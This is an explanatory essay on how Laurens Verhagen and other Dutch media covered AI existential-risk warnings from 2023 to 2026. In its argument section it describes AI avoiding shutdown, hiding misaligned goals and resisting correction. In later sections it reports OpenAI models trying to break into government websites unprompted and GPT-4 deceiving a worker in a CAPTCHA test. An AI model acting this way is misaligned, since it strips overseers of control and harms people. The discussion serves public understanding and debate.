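# Laurens Verhagen's reporting on AI existential risk in de Volkskrant

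## Who Laurens Verhagen is and what can be known of his AI coverage

Laurens Verhagen is a Dutch journalist who writes about technology and artificial intelligence (AI) for de Volkskrant, a national daily newspaper in the Netherlands. His subjects include people who warn about AI. The gravest of their warnings concerns existential risk: the chance that advanced AI wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. How a general newspaper handles such a claim matters to more people than its subscribers. The Scientific Council for Government Policy, which advises the Dutch government, holds that the growing press attention to AI feeds unrealistic hope as well as unrealistic fear, according to Ontwerpen aan de Journalistiek's *Bepaalt journalistieke aandacht voor AI het denken in Nederland?*

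De Volkskrant began as a Catholic trade-union paper. In 1965 it dropped the subtitle "Catholic daily for the Netherlands" and turned openly left-wing, and over the following decades it became a broad quality newspaper with a looser ideology. Its audience is the general public, few of whom can be expected to know the technical debate about AI. Pieter Klok became editor-in-chief in September 2019, according to inct's *Pieter Klok nieuwe hoofdredacteur de Volkskrant* (2019). His predecessor, Philippe Remarque, became director of journalism at the paper's owner, de Persgroep, now called DPG Media. The company has its own stake in AI. In *LLM's and the media*, the announcement of a talk, Remarque describes the publisher's newsroom experiments with AI and asks whether the technology will suffocate serious journalism or help it.

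Verhagen had not yet worked for a newspaper when Herwin Thole profiled him around 2011 for *Hoofdredacteuren bij de pers* (online since 2016), a collection about Dutch editors-in-chief. He had studied philosophy at the University of Amsterdam and had no training in journalism, which he believed people learn on the job. He first wanted to write about philosophy for a wider audience. He worked for Filosofie Magazine in 1998 and 1999, then for Webwereld, a news site about information technology. In 2006 he became editor-in-chief of NU.nl, an online-only site with 5.5 million unique visitors a month and a newsroom of thirteen. He mainly supervised, writing one article and three commentaries a month, plus a blog.

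Some of what he told Thole gives a standard for judging his later work. He conceded that speed and quality conflict in online news, and said he could accept mistakes as long as the site was open about its sources, so that readers could check where a story came from. He was stricter about advertising, which was NU.nl's only source of income. The sales staff regularly asked whether the newsroom could give some attention to an advertiser's products, and he refused. He said editors and advertisers had to be kept completely separate, and that he would not hold back a critical piece about a company that paid the site. An editor who thinks this way ought to notice the possible commercial interest when the head of an AI company talks about the dangers of AI. But these remarks are some fifteen years old, and they don't show whether he does so in his reporting.

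In February 2012 he moved to de Persgroep Digital, the online arm of de Volkskrant's publisher. *Laurens Verhagen naar de Persgroep Digital* (Huijzer, 2012) doesn't give his new job title. He presumably got the quality papers, since a colleague got the popular sites and the managing director spoke of a popular and a quality segment. Ironically, he had earlier written in the trade magazine De Journalist, during a debate about state support for the press, that newspapers begging for subsidy were exposing a decade of their own digital failures.

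Journa's *Laurens Verhagen*, an author page in an online index of journalists' work, lists 1,118 of his articles from 2014 to 2024, about two a week. They appeared in de Volkskrant and six other outlets, including the Flemish titles De Morgen, HLN and Humo, which have the same publisher as de Volkskrant.

The headlines give an idea of the range of Verhagen's work, of which existential risk is at most a small part. *NPO wil onafhankelijk van big tech blijven* (2021) is about the Dutch public broadcaster's wish to stay independent of the large technology companies. *Google geeft nu antwoorden met een chatbot* (2025) promised four tips for using Google's AI answers sensibly. He reviews books, including one by the historian Yuval Noah Harari in *Yuval Noah Harari orakelt in 'Nexus' over AI* (2024), and covers the people who run AI companies, as in *Anthropic-oprichter Dario Amodei bouwt aan AI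 en waarschuwt er tegelijk ook voor* (2026). He also writes a weekly column on whatever struck him most in technology and AI.

### How the argument for existential risk runs

A reader can't tell whether a reporter has presented the argument fairly without knowing what it is. It has three steps.

The argument begins with AI surpassing people in nearly every field, a condition known as superintelligence. Those fields include AI research and the skills that bring power, such as persuasion, planning, writing software and finding weak spots in other people's software. Once AI systems do much of the work of building their successors, people who hold this view expect progress to outpace the institutions that are supposed to supervise it.

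Developers train a modern AI by rewarding the outputs they like, rather than writing its aims into it line by line. A system that behaves well in training may therefore have picked up an aim that only resembles the one they intended. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's well-known, deliberately silly example is a machine that is given the task of making paperclips and ends up turning everything within reach into them. It does this without malice, because its goal takes no account of people. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and hard to achieve once the system is switched off, so a capable system has reason to gather resources and avoid shutdown, whatever its ultimate goal.

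The last step in the argument is that repair may come too late. People usually get new technology wrong at first and fix it afterwards, but a system more able than its operators can hide the mismatch, or resist correction, before anyone has understood the problem. This is usually called loss of control. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted second-hand in Corporate Crime Reporter's *Joep Meindertsma on the Existential Threat Posed by Artificial Intelligence*, says that on the current approach "we will eventually lose control over the machines". To conclude that this leads to extinction, one must also assume that the system's aims leave no room for human survival, an assumption popular accounts tend to skip.

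Critics usually dispute the claim about ability. They say that today's systems recombine human text without understanding it, and that building bigger ones won't produce superintelligence, or at least not soon. An article's date matters a lot in judging this reply, because a journalist who found it convincing in early 2023 was looking at much weaker systems than one who finds it convincing in 2026. Other critics accept the claim about ability but dispute the one about goals. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, for instance, has long argued that the urge to dominate comes from human evolution and that a machine won't have it unless someone builds it in. Still others expect engineers to catch problems one at a time, as they did with aircraft. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) reviews the tacit assumptions behind such arguments and lists controllability among its key terms.

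Two objections that are common in newspapers don't address any step of the argument. The distraction objection is that talk of extinction draws attention and policy away from the harm AI already does through discrimination, disinformation, job loss and the concentration of power. The self-interest objection is that AI companies gain from their own warnings, so the public should discount them. Both may be correct, and the argument could still be sound. An article that answers "AI could end humanity" with "the companies profit from saying so" gives readers useful information about the companies' motives, but not about whether AI is dangerous.

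### What a headline can and cannot show

The two listed articles that come closest to existential risk are the Harari review of October 2024 and the Amodei article of February 2026. For both, Journa supplies only a headline, a date and a link to the newspaper's site. A reader can tell from these that Verhagen wrote about the two men and when, but not what he thinks of them, whom he interviewed or what reasons he gave. At many newspapers an editor writes the headline to get the piece read, so a mocking verb may be the editor's choice rather than the reporter's. Two headlines out of well over a thousand articles are also no basis for saying how often he takes up the subject.

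Full copies of two other recent pieces are freely available, and they show how much a headline and the lines under it can differ from the article. For *Op deze vmbo-school mogen leerlingen AI gebruiken* (2026), Verhagen and de Zwaan visited a pre-vocational secondary school in Arnhem where teachers build their own AI learning apps. Nine pupils who were failing mathematics had practised with AI-supported material before their final exams. All nine passed, and their average mark rose from 4.5 to 7.5 on the Dutch ten-point scale. According to the lines under the headline, the AI apps produced this result, but experts have serious doubts. Both claims are somewhat misleading. Far down in the article, the reporters write that the rise can't be separated from the intensive help the pupils got from their teacher. And one of the experts, Tom Naberink, sees great opportunities in the technology, provided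 schools teach pupils to use it critically.

The other piece is a column from 25 April 2025, "AI-Aqsamoskee", which shares a newspaper page with a story about cancer in younger people, de Volkskrant's *Kanker bij 50-minners* (2025). The column's title is a pun on AI and the al-Aqsa mosque in Jerusalem, and the line below it mentions a fake video with real consequences. Verhagen aims most of the column's criticism at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, though the company's name appears in neither the title nor the line below it.

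### Four questions to put to an article

Because the argument has separate steps, a few questions help in judging how a reporter covers it. Whom does the reporter quote, and in what order? The first speaker usually frames the issue, and the last shapes the reader's final impression. Do readers get the reasoning, or just the conclusion? The best-known warning of 2023, the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement, is a single sentence that ranks extinction risk from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The Dutch weekly De Groene Amsterdammer printed it in translation with the names of some signatories, so readers learned that eminent people are worried but not why. Does someone who holds the view under attack get to answer objections? Does the reporter say what each speaker stands to gain? This applies to academics and campaigners as well as chief executives, though less money is involved.

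The school article does fairly well on these questions. Verhagen and de Zwaan open with two enthusiasts, a drama teacher who has come round to AI and Wim van der Schouw, the retired teacher who started the project. They then turn to the critic Remco Pijpers, of the education foundation Kennisnet, and to Naberink. After more from the school's own staff, the cultural sociologist Siri Beerends objects, and the article ends with the drama teacher and Van der Schouw.

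The reporters do include the critics' reasons, however. Pijpers fears that a teacher with a dashboard will watch graphs on a screen instead of facing the pupil. Beerends asks what happens to trust when young people no longer dare to say anything without a chatbot. The reporters also disclose that Naberink develops AI teaching tools and gives training courses, so readers can see that he has a commercial interest in his claim that AI tutors are now about as reliable as the average subject teacher. They offer no evidence for that claim, and nobody in the article disputes it. Two people wrote the article, so these choices can't be attributed to Verhagen alone.

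Verhagen wrote the column alone, and he takes a side in it. Far-right Israeli settlers had spread an AI-made video in which the mosque burns and a Jewish temple rises from the flames, which caused great anger in the Arab world. Verhagen quotes at length Barack Obama's warning about fake images and says Obama is right to worry. He then tests two video tools by requesting a video of a burning mosque. Google's Veo 2 returns a refusal, which he prints, and OpenAI's Sora produces two versions. This is good practice because readers see the evidence, and anyone with access to the tools could have repeated the test that week.

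He offers less evidence for his explanation. He writes that OpenAI used to boast of its safety measures and, in the current American political climate, no longer has any reason to keep them. He cites no source for that motive and includes no response from the company. A columnist may do this, and he may well be right, but it is a small version of the self-interest objection, with a political motive in place of the usual financial one. The column also shows that he doesn't treat every warning about AI as hype. Unlike extinction, the danger he takes seriously there is a present-day harm that he could reproduce himself in a few minutes.

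The remark closest to the existential-risk argument in either text comes from Beerends in the school article. She wants teachers to show pupils that AI "is not intelligent" and that people and scarce raw materials keep it going. She is talking about motivation, since she thinks pupils lose heart when they believe AI can do everything better. Taken as a general claim, though, her remark denies the ability step of the argument, and the paper prints it without a reply. That hardly matters in a story about homework, but an article about existential risk would need a response from someone who thinks the machines' abilities are real.

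## How the two warnings of 2023 were reported

Existential risk became front-page news within about ten weeks in the spring of 2023. In late March the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published the pause letter. At the start of May Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies most of today's AI, announced he was leaving Google so he could speak freely about its dangers. The extinction statement followed on 30 May, and Hinton was one of its first signatories.

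The letter, Hinton's departure and the statement all fell within Verhagen's beat, and he probably wrote about at least some of them. But no article of his on any of the three has been found. Journa displays only 75 of his articles, none from 2023. It is not known whom he quoted that spring or whether the warnings convinced him.

Other people's pieces in de Volkskrant can't fill the gap. On 13 June Mark Thiessen, of the think tank De Nieuwe Vrije Eeuw, and Kees Verhoeven, a former member of parliament, explained in the paper a petition about AI that they presented to the House of Representatives that day. Two weeks later Arets and Wernaart (2023) called for a tax on AI, at least in the headline of *Het is de hoogste tijd voor een AI-belasting*. These outsiders' opinions show what an editor thought worth printing, which may have little to do with what the technology reporter believed. The two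 warnings themselves, and other newsrooms' coverage of them, do at least show what a careful reporter could have told readers at the time.

### What the two documents asked for

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the Future of Life Institute's letter dated 22 March, asks all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It calls for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose one if the laboratories don't agree to it quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules, and outside auditors would check that everyone follows them. Work on AI in general could continue. The letter also calls for new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, watermarks for synthetic material, liability for damage and public money for safety research.

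The letter's signatories give their reasons as four questions. Two concern harms that were already visible or close at hand, namely machines flooding the public with propaganda and the automation of jobs. The other two concern nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and the loss of control of civilisation. The signatories never use the word "extinction" or explain how people would lose control. That explanation is left to the books cited in the first footnote, by Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell, among others.

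The organisers themselves mixed the two kinds of worry. Akhil (2023), in the *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, summed up the case for a pause by listing harms including discrimination, disinformation, autonomous weapons, theft of intellectual property, and damage to labour markets and the environment. Most of these are present-day harms. The "key message", in Akhil's words, was that societies need time to adapt. A reporter who wrote in March 2023 that the letter was about fake news and jobs would have been partly right, and could have cited the organisers in support.

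The extinction statement is a very different document. In one sentence, its signatories declare that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It includes no pause, law or deadline. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind could probably sign it because the head of an AI company can agree with all of it without changing what the company does.

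The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also goes beyond what the signatories agreed to, because it puts the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War". Calling two dangers priorities doesn't mean that they are equally large or likely. A city, for example, can give priority to both floods and fires while expecting far more fires. A journalist working from the headline would therefore attribute an estimate to several hundred scientists who never made it.

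### Who signed

The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the field's highest prize, with Hinton and Yann LeCun. Bengio signed both documents, but Hinton signed only the second. The New York Times reporter Cade Metz explained in *‘The godfather of AI’ leaves Google and warns of danger ahead* that Hinton hadn't signed either of the two open letters on AI then in circulation, because he didn't want to criticise Google or other companies in public before he had resigned.

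His departure was an easier story for reporters than either document because it was about a person. Hinton told Metz that part of him regretted his life's work, and that he consoled himself by thinking somebody else would have done it. Like the letter, he warned of both near and distant dangers. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) mentions convincing hoaxes, but also his advice that scientists make sure they can control AI before expanding it further. Later that month NPR (2023) quoted his estimate of when machines might overtake people. His view of the danger had changed because he now thought this might be only five years away, after long believing it was 30 to 50.

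The Dutch names were the obvious local angle for a Dutch newspaper. The trade publication Computable reported that the letter was backed by Jeroen van den Hoven, professor of ethics and technology in Delft, Christoph Weniger of the University of Amsterdam, and Jeroen Franse, a machine-learning specialist at the bank ABN Amro. Of the three, only Weniger, a theoretical physicist and not an AI researcher, appears on the letter's own list. Computable may still be right about the other two, because the version of 5 May prints only a little over a hundred of the 27,565 names.

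Computable was almost certainly wrong about another name. It counted Hassabis, the chief executive of DeepMind, among those who wanted a pause. The printed selection includes three DeepMind researchers, Victoria Krakovna, Zachary Kenton and Ramana Kumar, but not Hassabis, and a list of the most prominent signatories would hardly omit him. The mistake is small, but it changes the story by suggesting that the head of a leading laboratory had asked for his own work to stop.

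Reporters had to be careful even with the number of signatories. On 31 March Akhil put it at over 30,000, while Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* gave just over 1,800 the same day. Presumably the institute had not yet checked most of the names. It was safest to give a date with the figure.

### What readers were told

In late 2023, according to Ontwerpen aan de Journalistiek, nobody had yet studied which stories about AI Dutch journalists uphold and which they criticise. Verhagen's work therefore can't be compared with a Dutch average, but a few individual articles give some idea of how well or badly such reporting could be done.

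Computable's report on the letter is short and mostly accurate. It makes clear that the signatories didn't want to halt all AI development, a point that critics of the letter often missed. But it does poorly on the four questions from the previous section. It includes no independent expert or critic, doesn't say what the signatories stood to gain, and ends with a link for readers who want to sign. It also leaves out the worry about jobs. It presents nonhuman minds beyond anyone's control as a real threat and turns to propaganda in the next sentence, without indicating that these are separate problems that need separate evidence.

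Two months later Computable opened its article on the extinction statement by claiming that the risk of human extinction from AI is of the same order of magnitude as the risk from nuclear war. That claim was the press release's headline, not the signed sentence. The article then assured readers that the people behind the warning weren't "gekkies" (crackpots) but a good part of the AI elite. This was true, and it mattered because many readers in 2023 must have assumed the opposite. But it is an argument from authority and gives a sceptical reader nothing to examine.

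More usefully, Reuters telephoned people whose work the letter cites, and four of them had concerns. The Star's *Elon Musk’s AI letter is a ‘hot mess’ of hype, say critics* (2023) likewise led with the complaint that the letter misrepresents an academic paper. The first item in the letter's footnotes is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues about the harm done by large language models. The letter cites it to support a sentence about AI with "human-competitive intelligence". *Stochastic Parrots* denies that such systems understand anything, so Bender, Gebru and their colleagues had good reason to object. Reuters also reported that Elon Musk's foundation was a major donor to the institute behind the letter, correcting an earlier version of the story that called the foundation the primary donor.

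*Ik heb de gevaren van AI niet ernstig genoeg genomen* (Deckmyn, 2023), a long interview with Bengio in the Flemish newspaper De Standaard, may well be the fullest account in Dutch from that spring or summer. Bengio explained how a harmless system becomes dangerous. Someone can turn a program that only answers questions into one that acts, he said, by asking it which available action brings a goal closer and then carrying out the answer. He compared the danger to how humans have treated other species. People have wiped out about a thousand species in the past few centuries, he said, without wanting them dead, because the animals stood between people and more land or money.

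Nobody else is interviewed, but Deckmyn puts the opposing case himself. He asks about the sincerity of Altman's call for regulation, the researchers who expect progress to take much longer, and LeCun, who in Deckmyn's summary sees no point in worrying about something so far off. Bengio corrects him, saying that as he understands LeCun, they both expect machines to become smarter than people in less than a century, but LeCun expects engineers to solve the problem when it arrives. Newspapers often reduced the dispute to one between people who think superintelligence is near and people who think it is fantasy, but this exchange shows two of the field's founders disagreeing about whether the problem can be left until it arrives.

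Bengio also said that he had known before publication that no pause would follow. He signed anyway, and when a reporter asked, he said he thought the letter had succeeded because it got the discussion going. As a demand, it failed completely, since no laboratory paused and the companies went past GPT-4 long ago.

His forecasts have held up unevenly. In July 2023 he considered existing systems too stupid to be really dangerous, but thought that one step up, "GPT-5 or so", could be. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 without a catastrophe. But systems that act on their own, which were clumsy hobby projects in 2023, have become ordinary products. In September 2026 EenVandaag's *AI doet steeds meer uit zichzelf* reported that OpenAI models had tried to break into American government websites without being told to. Bengio and Hinton are no less worried than they were. Both later signed a call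 that went well beyond a six-month pause. As described in The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*, it would prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it.

### The range of Dutch opinion

A reporter in Amsterdam could find researchers with these views in the Netherlands as well as in Montreal and Toronto. The researchers Wim Nuijten and Daniel Kapitan supported a pause in *AI has the potential to save humanity*, an article in Cursor, the journalistic magazine of Eindhoven University of Technology. The title continues "but also to wipe it out", so at least one Dutch university magazine put extinction in a headline within weeks of the letter.

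The applied research institute TNO took the alarm seriously but treated it as a more familiar problem, the accountability of technology companies. TNO's *Giant AI goes down the European road* (2023) observes that the five largest had put 223 billion dollars into AI and still weren't doing "what we want".

Others thought the warnings were a distraction or worse. In June, Computable (2023) published the views of a lecturer at Delft University of Technology who studies how organisations build AI into critical processes, under a headline accusing the AI industry of misleading people. His field, system safety, examines accidents in whole systems of people, rules and machines. He is an interesting critic because he distrusted this particular alarm even though his work is about keeping such systems under control.

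Marleen Stikker, an internet pioneer and the director of the Amsterdam research institute Waag, was blunter. Asked in HUMAN's *Het is tijd om van onze techno-angst af te komen* (2023) whether people should worry that AI would soon lead a life of its own, she answered "Onzin" (nonsense). In July 2023 that was a defensible description of the chatbots people were using. The break-in attempts of 2026 don't show that AI will kill anyone, but they do make the one-word answer inadequate. Someone who shares her view now has to say which kinds of independent behaviour matter and why the known cases don't.

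In *Het monster van AI blijkt vooral de weerspiegeling van menselijk gebrek*, the philosopher Gerben Bakker objected to doom thinking itself. He thought there was more than enough at stake without Terminators, and that frightening people about things they don't understand only feeds the monster. His essay is also an example of how the two warnings were confused as they were retold. He writes that the Center for AI Safety asked for a halt, but that request came from the pause letter, and the center's statement, which he attacks, contains nothing so specific.

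In November 2023, Algemeen Dagblad quoted Henk van Ess, a specialist in online research. According to Ontwerpen aan de Journalistiek, he considered talk of containing and controlling AI dangerous in itself, because fear might stifle a useful technology. Joep Meindertsma, the Utrecht-based founder of the protest group PauseAI, told Meaker (2023), in *Safety First*, that he cried every other day. WIRED, which published her article, called the fears of such groups "far-fetched, but not that far-fetched". A profile like this shows readers what it is like to believe the argument, but they learn the argument itself only if the rest of the article explains it.

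### The distraction objection

Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the research institute DAIR, made the best-known version of the distraction objection. Within days of the pause letter, she and her co-authors on the stochastic-parrots paper replied that AI is already causing harm through what people and companies do with automated systems. Their examples were worker exploitation, data taken without consent, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They argued that worrying about imaginary digital minds draws attention away from these harms. The Dutch magazine De Groene Amsterdammer covered DAIR's objection on 30 November 2023, in an article that opens with the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, talking about human extinction in the run-up to his AI summit. Critics of his approach thought it mainly served the big technology companies.

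Torben Swoboda and colleagues, in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), noted that critics had made such objections mostly in the popular media and that academic work had rarely treated them rigorously. They reconstructed the distraction objection as an explicit argument in order to assess it. This is helpful because the objection depends on two premises that newspaper versions seldom separate. The first is that talk of extinction reduces attention to present-day harms, and the second is that the attention lost is worth more than whatever the talk achieves.

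Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the first premise in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025). In three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total, they showed people news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate effects on society, or its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present-day harms, which still concerned them much more.

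This is fairly strong evidence about readers, and it concerns what a newspaper produces. It is weaker evidence about editors and ministers, whose time is limited. Sunak, for example, could have devoted his summit to discrimination by algorithms but didn't. Still, the European Union kept negotiating its AI Act during the same months and adopted it in 2024, and that law deals largely with uses of AI that already exist. People who claim that the extinction debate displaced policy on present-day harms should be able to name a policy it displaced.

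Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, gave the standard reply on the day the statement came out. Societies can manage several risks at once, he wrote in remarks that NPR quoted: "it's not 'either/or' but 'yes/and.'" He listed bias, misinformation and cyberattacks among the urgent risks. He seems right about what a society can do, but his reply is less convincing when applied to a front page, which has room for one main story. It is also a little at odds with the statement, which mentions extinction but none of the urgent risks he listed. The pause letter demanded liability, audits and watermarks, which would have helped against several of the harms Gebru cares about. Her objection therefore fits the extinction statement better than the letter she first aimed it at.

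The second premise is harder to defend on its own. Time spent on extinction risk is wasted if the chance of extinction is practically zero, but well spent if the chance is a few per cent. So the objection depends on a prior judgement about how capable AI can become. Gebru and her colleagues are consistent, because they reject the claim that these systems are intelligent. A journalist who isn't sure about that can't simply adopt their conclusion.

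Their point about responsibility still holds. If a newspaper writes that AI may escape control, readers may picture a machine with a will of its own and forget the company that built it, chose to release it and earns money from it. Surveys of how worried people are do not address that problem, but a reporter can largely solve it by naming the company and asking what it did.

Verhagen did name the company in his 2025 column about the fake mosque video, but nothing known of his work shows him making or rejecting the objection that talk of extinction distracts from present-day harms. A writer can take such harms seriously without sharing that objection, as Hendrycks does. Verhagen's views could also be confused with those of Paul Verhagen, a data scientist and geopolitical analyst at the think tank HCSS. Paul Verhagen commented when Dutch radio returned to the question in 2026, in NPO Radio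 1's *'Onevenredig' veel aandacht voor doemscenario's AI?*, saying that the fundamental problem is the lack of democratic control over technology.

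## How he treats people who warn about AI: Harari, Amodei and the alarm of 2026

Verhagen wrote about the historian Yuval Noah Harari in October 2024 and about Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, in February 2026, but only the headlines of those articles are known. The two men's warnings are public, though, and differ enough that a reporter could easily accept one and reject the other.

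### Harari's *Nexus*

Harari became famous with *Sapiens*, a history of humankind. *Nexus* is his history of the networks through which people share information. *Review of “Nexus”* (Konch, 2025) describes the book's three parts, which move from human networks to inorganic ones and end with a critique of government by algorithm. Harari denies that more information makes people wiser. The printing press, for example, also spread fears about witchcraft.

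Harari thinks AI is more dangerous than the printing press because it can act. A computer can choose which books to print and even write them, which a press can't do. One of his main examples is Facebook in Myanmar, where recommendation algorithms spread hatred of the Rohingya minority before the massacres of 2017. The company wanted people to spend more time on the site, and outrage kept them there. This resembles the step about goals in the argument for existential risk, because a system with a badly chosen aim helped to get people killed, but the system was fairly stupid rather than superintelligent. The sales text for Penguin Random House's *Nexus* goes further, describing a network that "threatens to annihilate us".

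The full headline of Verhagen's review is "Yuval Noah Harari orakelt in 'Nexus' over AI, en hij vertilt zich regelmatig". *Orakelen* means to make pronouncements like an oracle, and *zich vertillen* means to hurt oneself by lifting something too heavy. Both verbs criticise Harari, and a reviewer could have chosen them whether he took the danger of AI seriously and found Harari a poor guide to it or thought the danger was imaginary. It is unknown which view Verhagen holds or what faults he found.

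Another reviewer, Daniel Immerwahr, suggests what overreaching might mean here. In a review for The Atlantic, excerpted in The Week, he granted that Harari writes well "at the scale of the species" but noted his "taste for provocative simplifications". This criticizes Harari's method, and it applies to what he writes about witches as much as to what he writes about computers.

Harari's evidence about AI is sometimes weak too. He retells a safety test in which GPT-4 got a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out, by pretending to have bad eyesight. *Nexus* presents this as a machine coming up with a lie by itself, but the testers had suggested the site where it found the worker, and they carried out the steps on its behalf. A reviewer who objected in 2024 would have been right about the example but wrong to conclude from it that machines don't do such things, as the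 break-in attempts by OpenAI's models in 2026 showed. Testing the claim itself would have required better evidence, which reviewers of popular books seldom have room to look for.

Harari was already alarmed the year before the book, when he signed the pause letter. He sells books about the danger, so he has a financial interest in raising the alarm, though a smaller one than someone who runs an AI company.

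### Amodei, who builds what he warns about

The headline of Verhagen's article of 24 February 2026 is much more neutral: Anthropic's founder is building AI and also warning about it. Amodei had made the same point himself in "The Adolescence of Technology", an essay published on 26 January, which Kahn (2026) describes as 20,000 words long in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*. Verhagen's article appeared four weeks later and probably discussed the essay, though something else may have prompted the article.

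Amodei warns about more than extinction. He covers AI systems that act against their makers' intentions, people who use AI to build biological weapons, governments that use it to seize or keep power, and mass unemployment. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) summed up the danger as "civilization-level damage" unless people intervene quickly and sensibly. He also dislikes what he calls doomerism. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic CEO warns humanity may not be ready for advanced AI* (2026), he thinks it peaked in 2023 and 2024 and was often expressed in exaggerated language. When he told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", he didn't say that everyone would die, so a journalist who lists him among the people predicting extinction is exaggerating what he said.

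Anthropic's usual explanation for building the technology Amodei warns about is that somebody will build powerful AI anyway, and that it is better for cautious people to be among the leaders, where they can study the dangers and influence the rules. This assumes that the technology is coming whatever Anthropic does, and that Anthropic is more careful than its competitors. In the essay Amodei calls the period ahead "both turbulent and inevitable". The word "inevitable" is convenient for him, because if powerful AI is coming anyway, he is responsible only for how well it goes. But a company that raises billions to build the most capable models makes their arrival more likely and gives its competitors a reason to hurry.

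A profile needs the answer, because Amodei looks like a simple hypocrite without it. It also needs this reply to the answer, because readers otherwise get only the company's account of itself. It is unknown whether Verhagen included either.

Tom's Guide's *Anthropic's CEO just warned everyone that the next big AI risk* reported that Amodei's essay lists AI companies themselves among the dangers, which makes him harder to classify. They control the data centres and the best models, and some reach hundreds of millions of people every day. He admits this is awkward for the head of such a company to say.

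### The alarm of September 2026

In early September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher formerly at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". His post on X drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed him, put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%, and said the company had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. De Volkskrant covered the resignation in its technology section and quoted Coxon's charge that both companies act irresponsibly in the headline. The Dutch digital-rights group Bits of Freedom links to the article in *Nu het AI-monster zich tegen de maker keert* (2026) but doesn't name the writer, who may have been Verhagen. No article about the alarm that is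 definitely his has been found.

A Dutch quarrel about television followed. On 10 September Alexander Klöpping, an entrepreneur who explains technology to large audiences, discussed the chance of extinction on the talk show Eva and said that some scientists even had a specific prediction. In a letter to the magazine Vrij Nederland, eleven critics asked why one television personality without the right expertise gets so much room, almost unchallenged, to explain a disputed technical subject. The computer scientist Felienne Hermans signed first. The others include the AI professors Antal van den Bosch and Iris van Rooij, the digital strategist Ilyaz Nasrullah, the journalist Laurens Vreekamp and Siri Beerends, the sociologist who objected to AI in Verhagen and de Zwaan's school article. Verhagen did not sign, and nothing connects him with the letter. In October HP/De Tijd's *‘Met een AI-brein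 kun je geen zin meer zelf afmaken’* (2026) brought Hermans together with another technology expert, Bert Hubert, to discuss whether extinction is a realistic fear or science fiction.

### The self-interest objection

Many people thought the September warnings were advertising. Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public, at a possible valuation of two trillion dollars, and warning that AI might kill everyone also implies that it is very powerful. Critics called Hubinger's post "fear marketing", Axios reported. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, went further, describing the extinction story as one that the AI industry itself has imposed.

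Dutch critics suspected other motives as well. One suggestion in the discussion on NPO Radio 1 was that the companies wanted to keep control of regulation before the American midterm elections, since the Democrats were asking for stricter rules. Nasrullah thought the companies were shifting responsibility for the danger by calling on governments to act, as social media companies had done before them. He wanted the law to hold AI companies liable for what their machines do. He has since made the general case in a book about what he calls the false promise of AI. Helt (2026), in *Ilyaz Nasrullah over AI in de journalistiek*, describes the book as an attempt to make the public more critical of the companies' claims.

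These accusations don't all fit together. If the warnings are marketing, the people who issue them don't have to believe them, but Nadia Benaissa, who wrote the Bits of Freedom article, assumes that they do. In her view the developers ignored the harm AI was doing to others, including people killed in war, and became alarmed only when AI might turn on its makers. That is a moral charge, and the developers could still be right about the danger. Nasrullah's point about liability also holds whether or not extinction is likely, and if anything it matters more if the warnings are right.

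The usual reply to the self-interest objection is that a motive is a reason to check a claim, but it isn't evidence of whether the claim is true. If a roofer who would profit from the repair says your roof leaks, it makes sense to inspect the roof before believing or dismissing him.

It helps a little to ask whether a salesman would choose to give a given warning. He would say "Our product is extremely powerful", but "We have no plan for controlling it" seems a strange thing to tell investors just before a share sale, and many observers thought Hubinger had simply blundered. The objection that candour is good for Anthropic's image as the ethical AI company can't help a reader decide whether to believe a particular warning, because if alarm counts as marketing, presumably reassurance would too, and the objection would apply whatever the company said.

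Warnings from people with less to gain are better evidence. Coxon left Anthropic after four months, and his shares would have started to vest after six. "I left before any of my equity vested", he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He still has a financial interest in OpenAI through his equity there, but he accused OpenAI too, which seems unlikely to raise its value. Researchers who had left Google over safety had mostly done so after years of work, presumably with vested shares. A few days after Coxon, one of them, formerly of Google DeepMind, warned that AI could wipe out humanity, according to Nieuws.nl's *Opnieuw waarschuwt AI-onderzoeker dat AI mensheid kan uitroeien* (2026). Hinton, who no longer works for Google, has put the chance of extinction at 10 to 20%. Bengio has spent his career mainly at a university.

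This shows that some people who don't sell AI are also afraid of it. But the warnings aren't all independent evidence, because many of the people giving them know one another, have read the same books and learned to think about the problem in the same few places. If their shared reasoning contains a mistake, many of them could repeat it, whether or not they own shares in AI companies.

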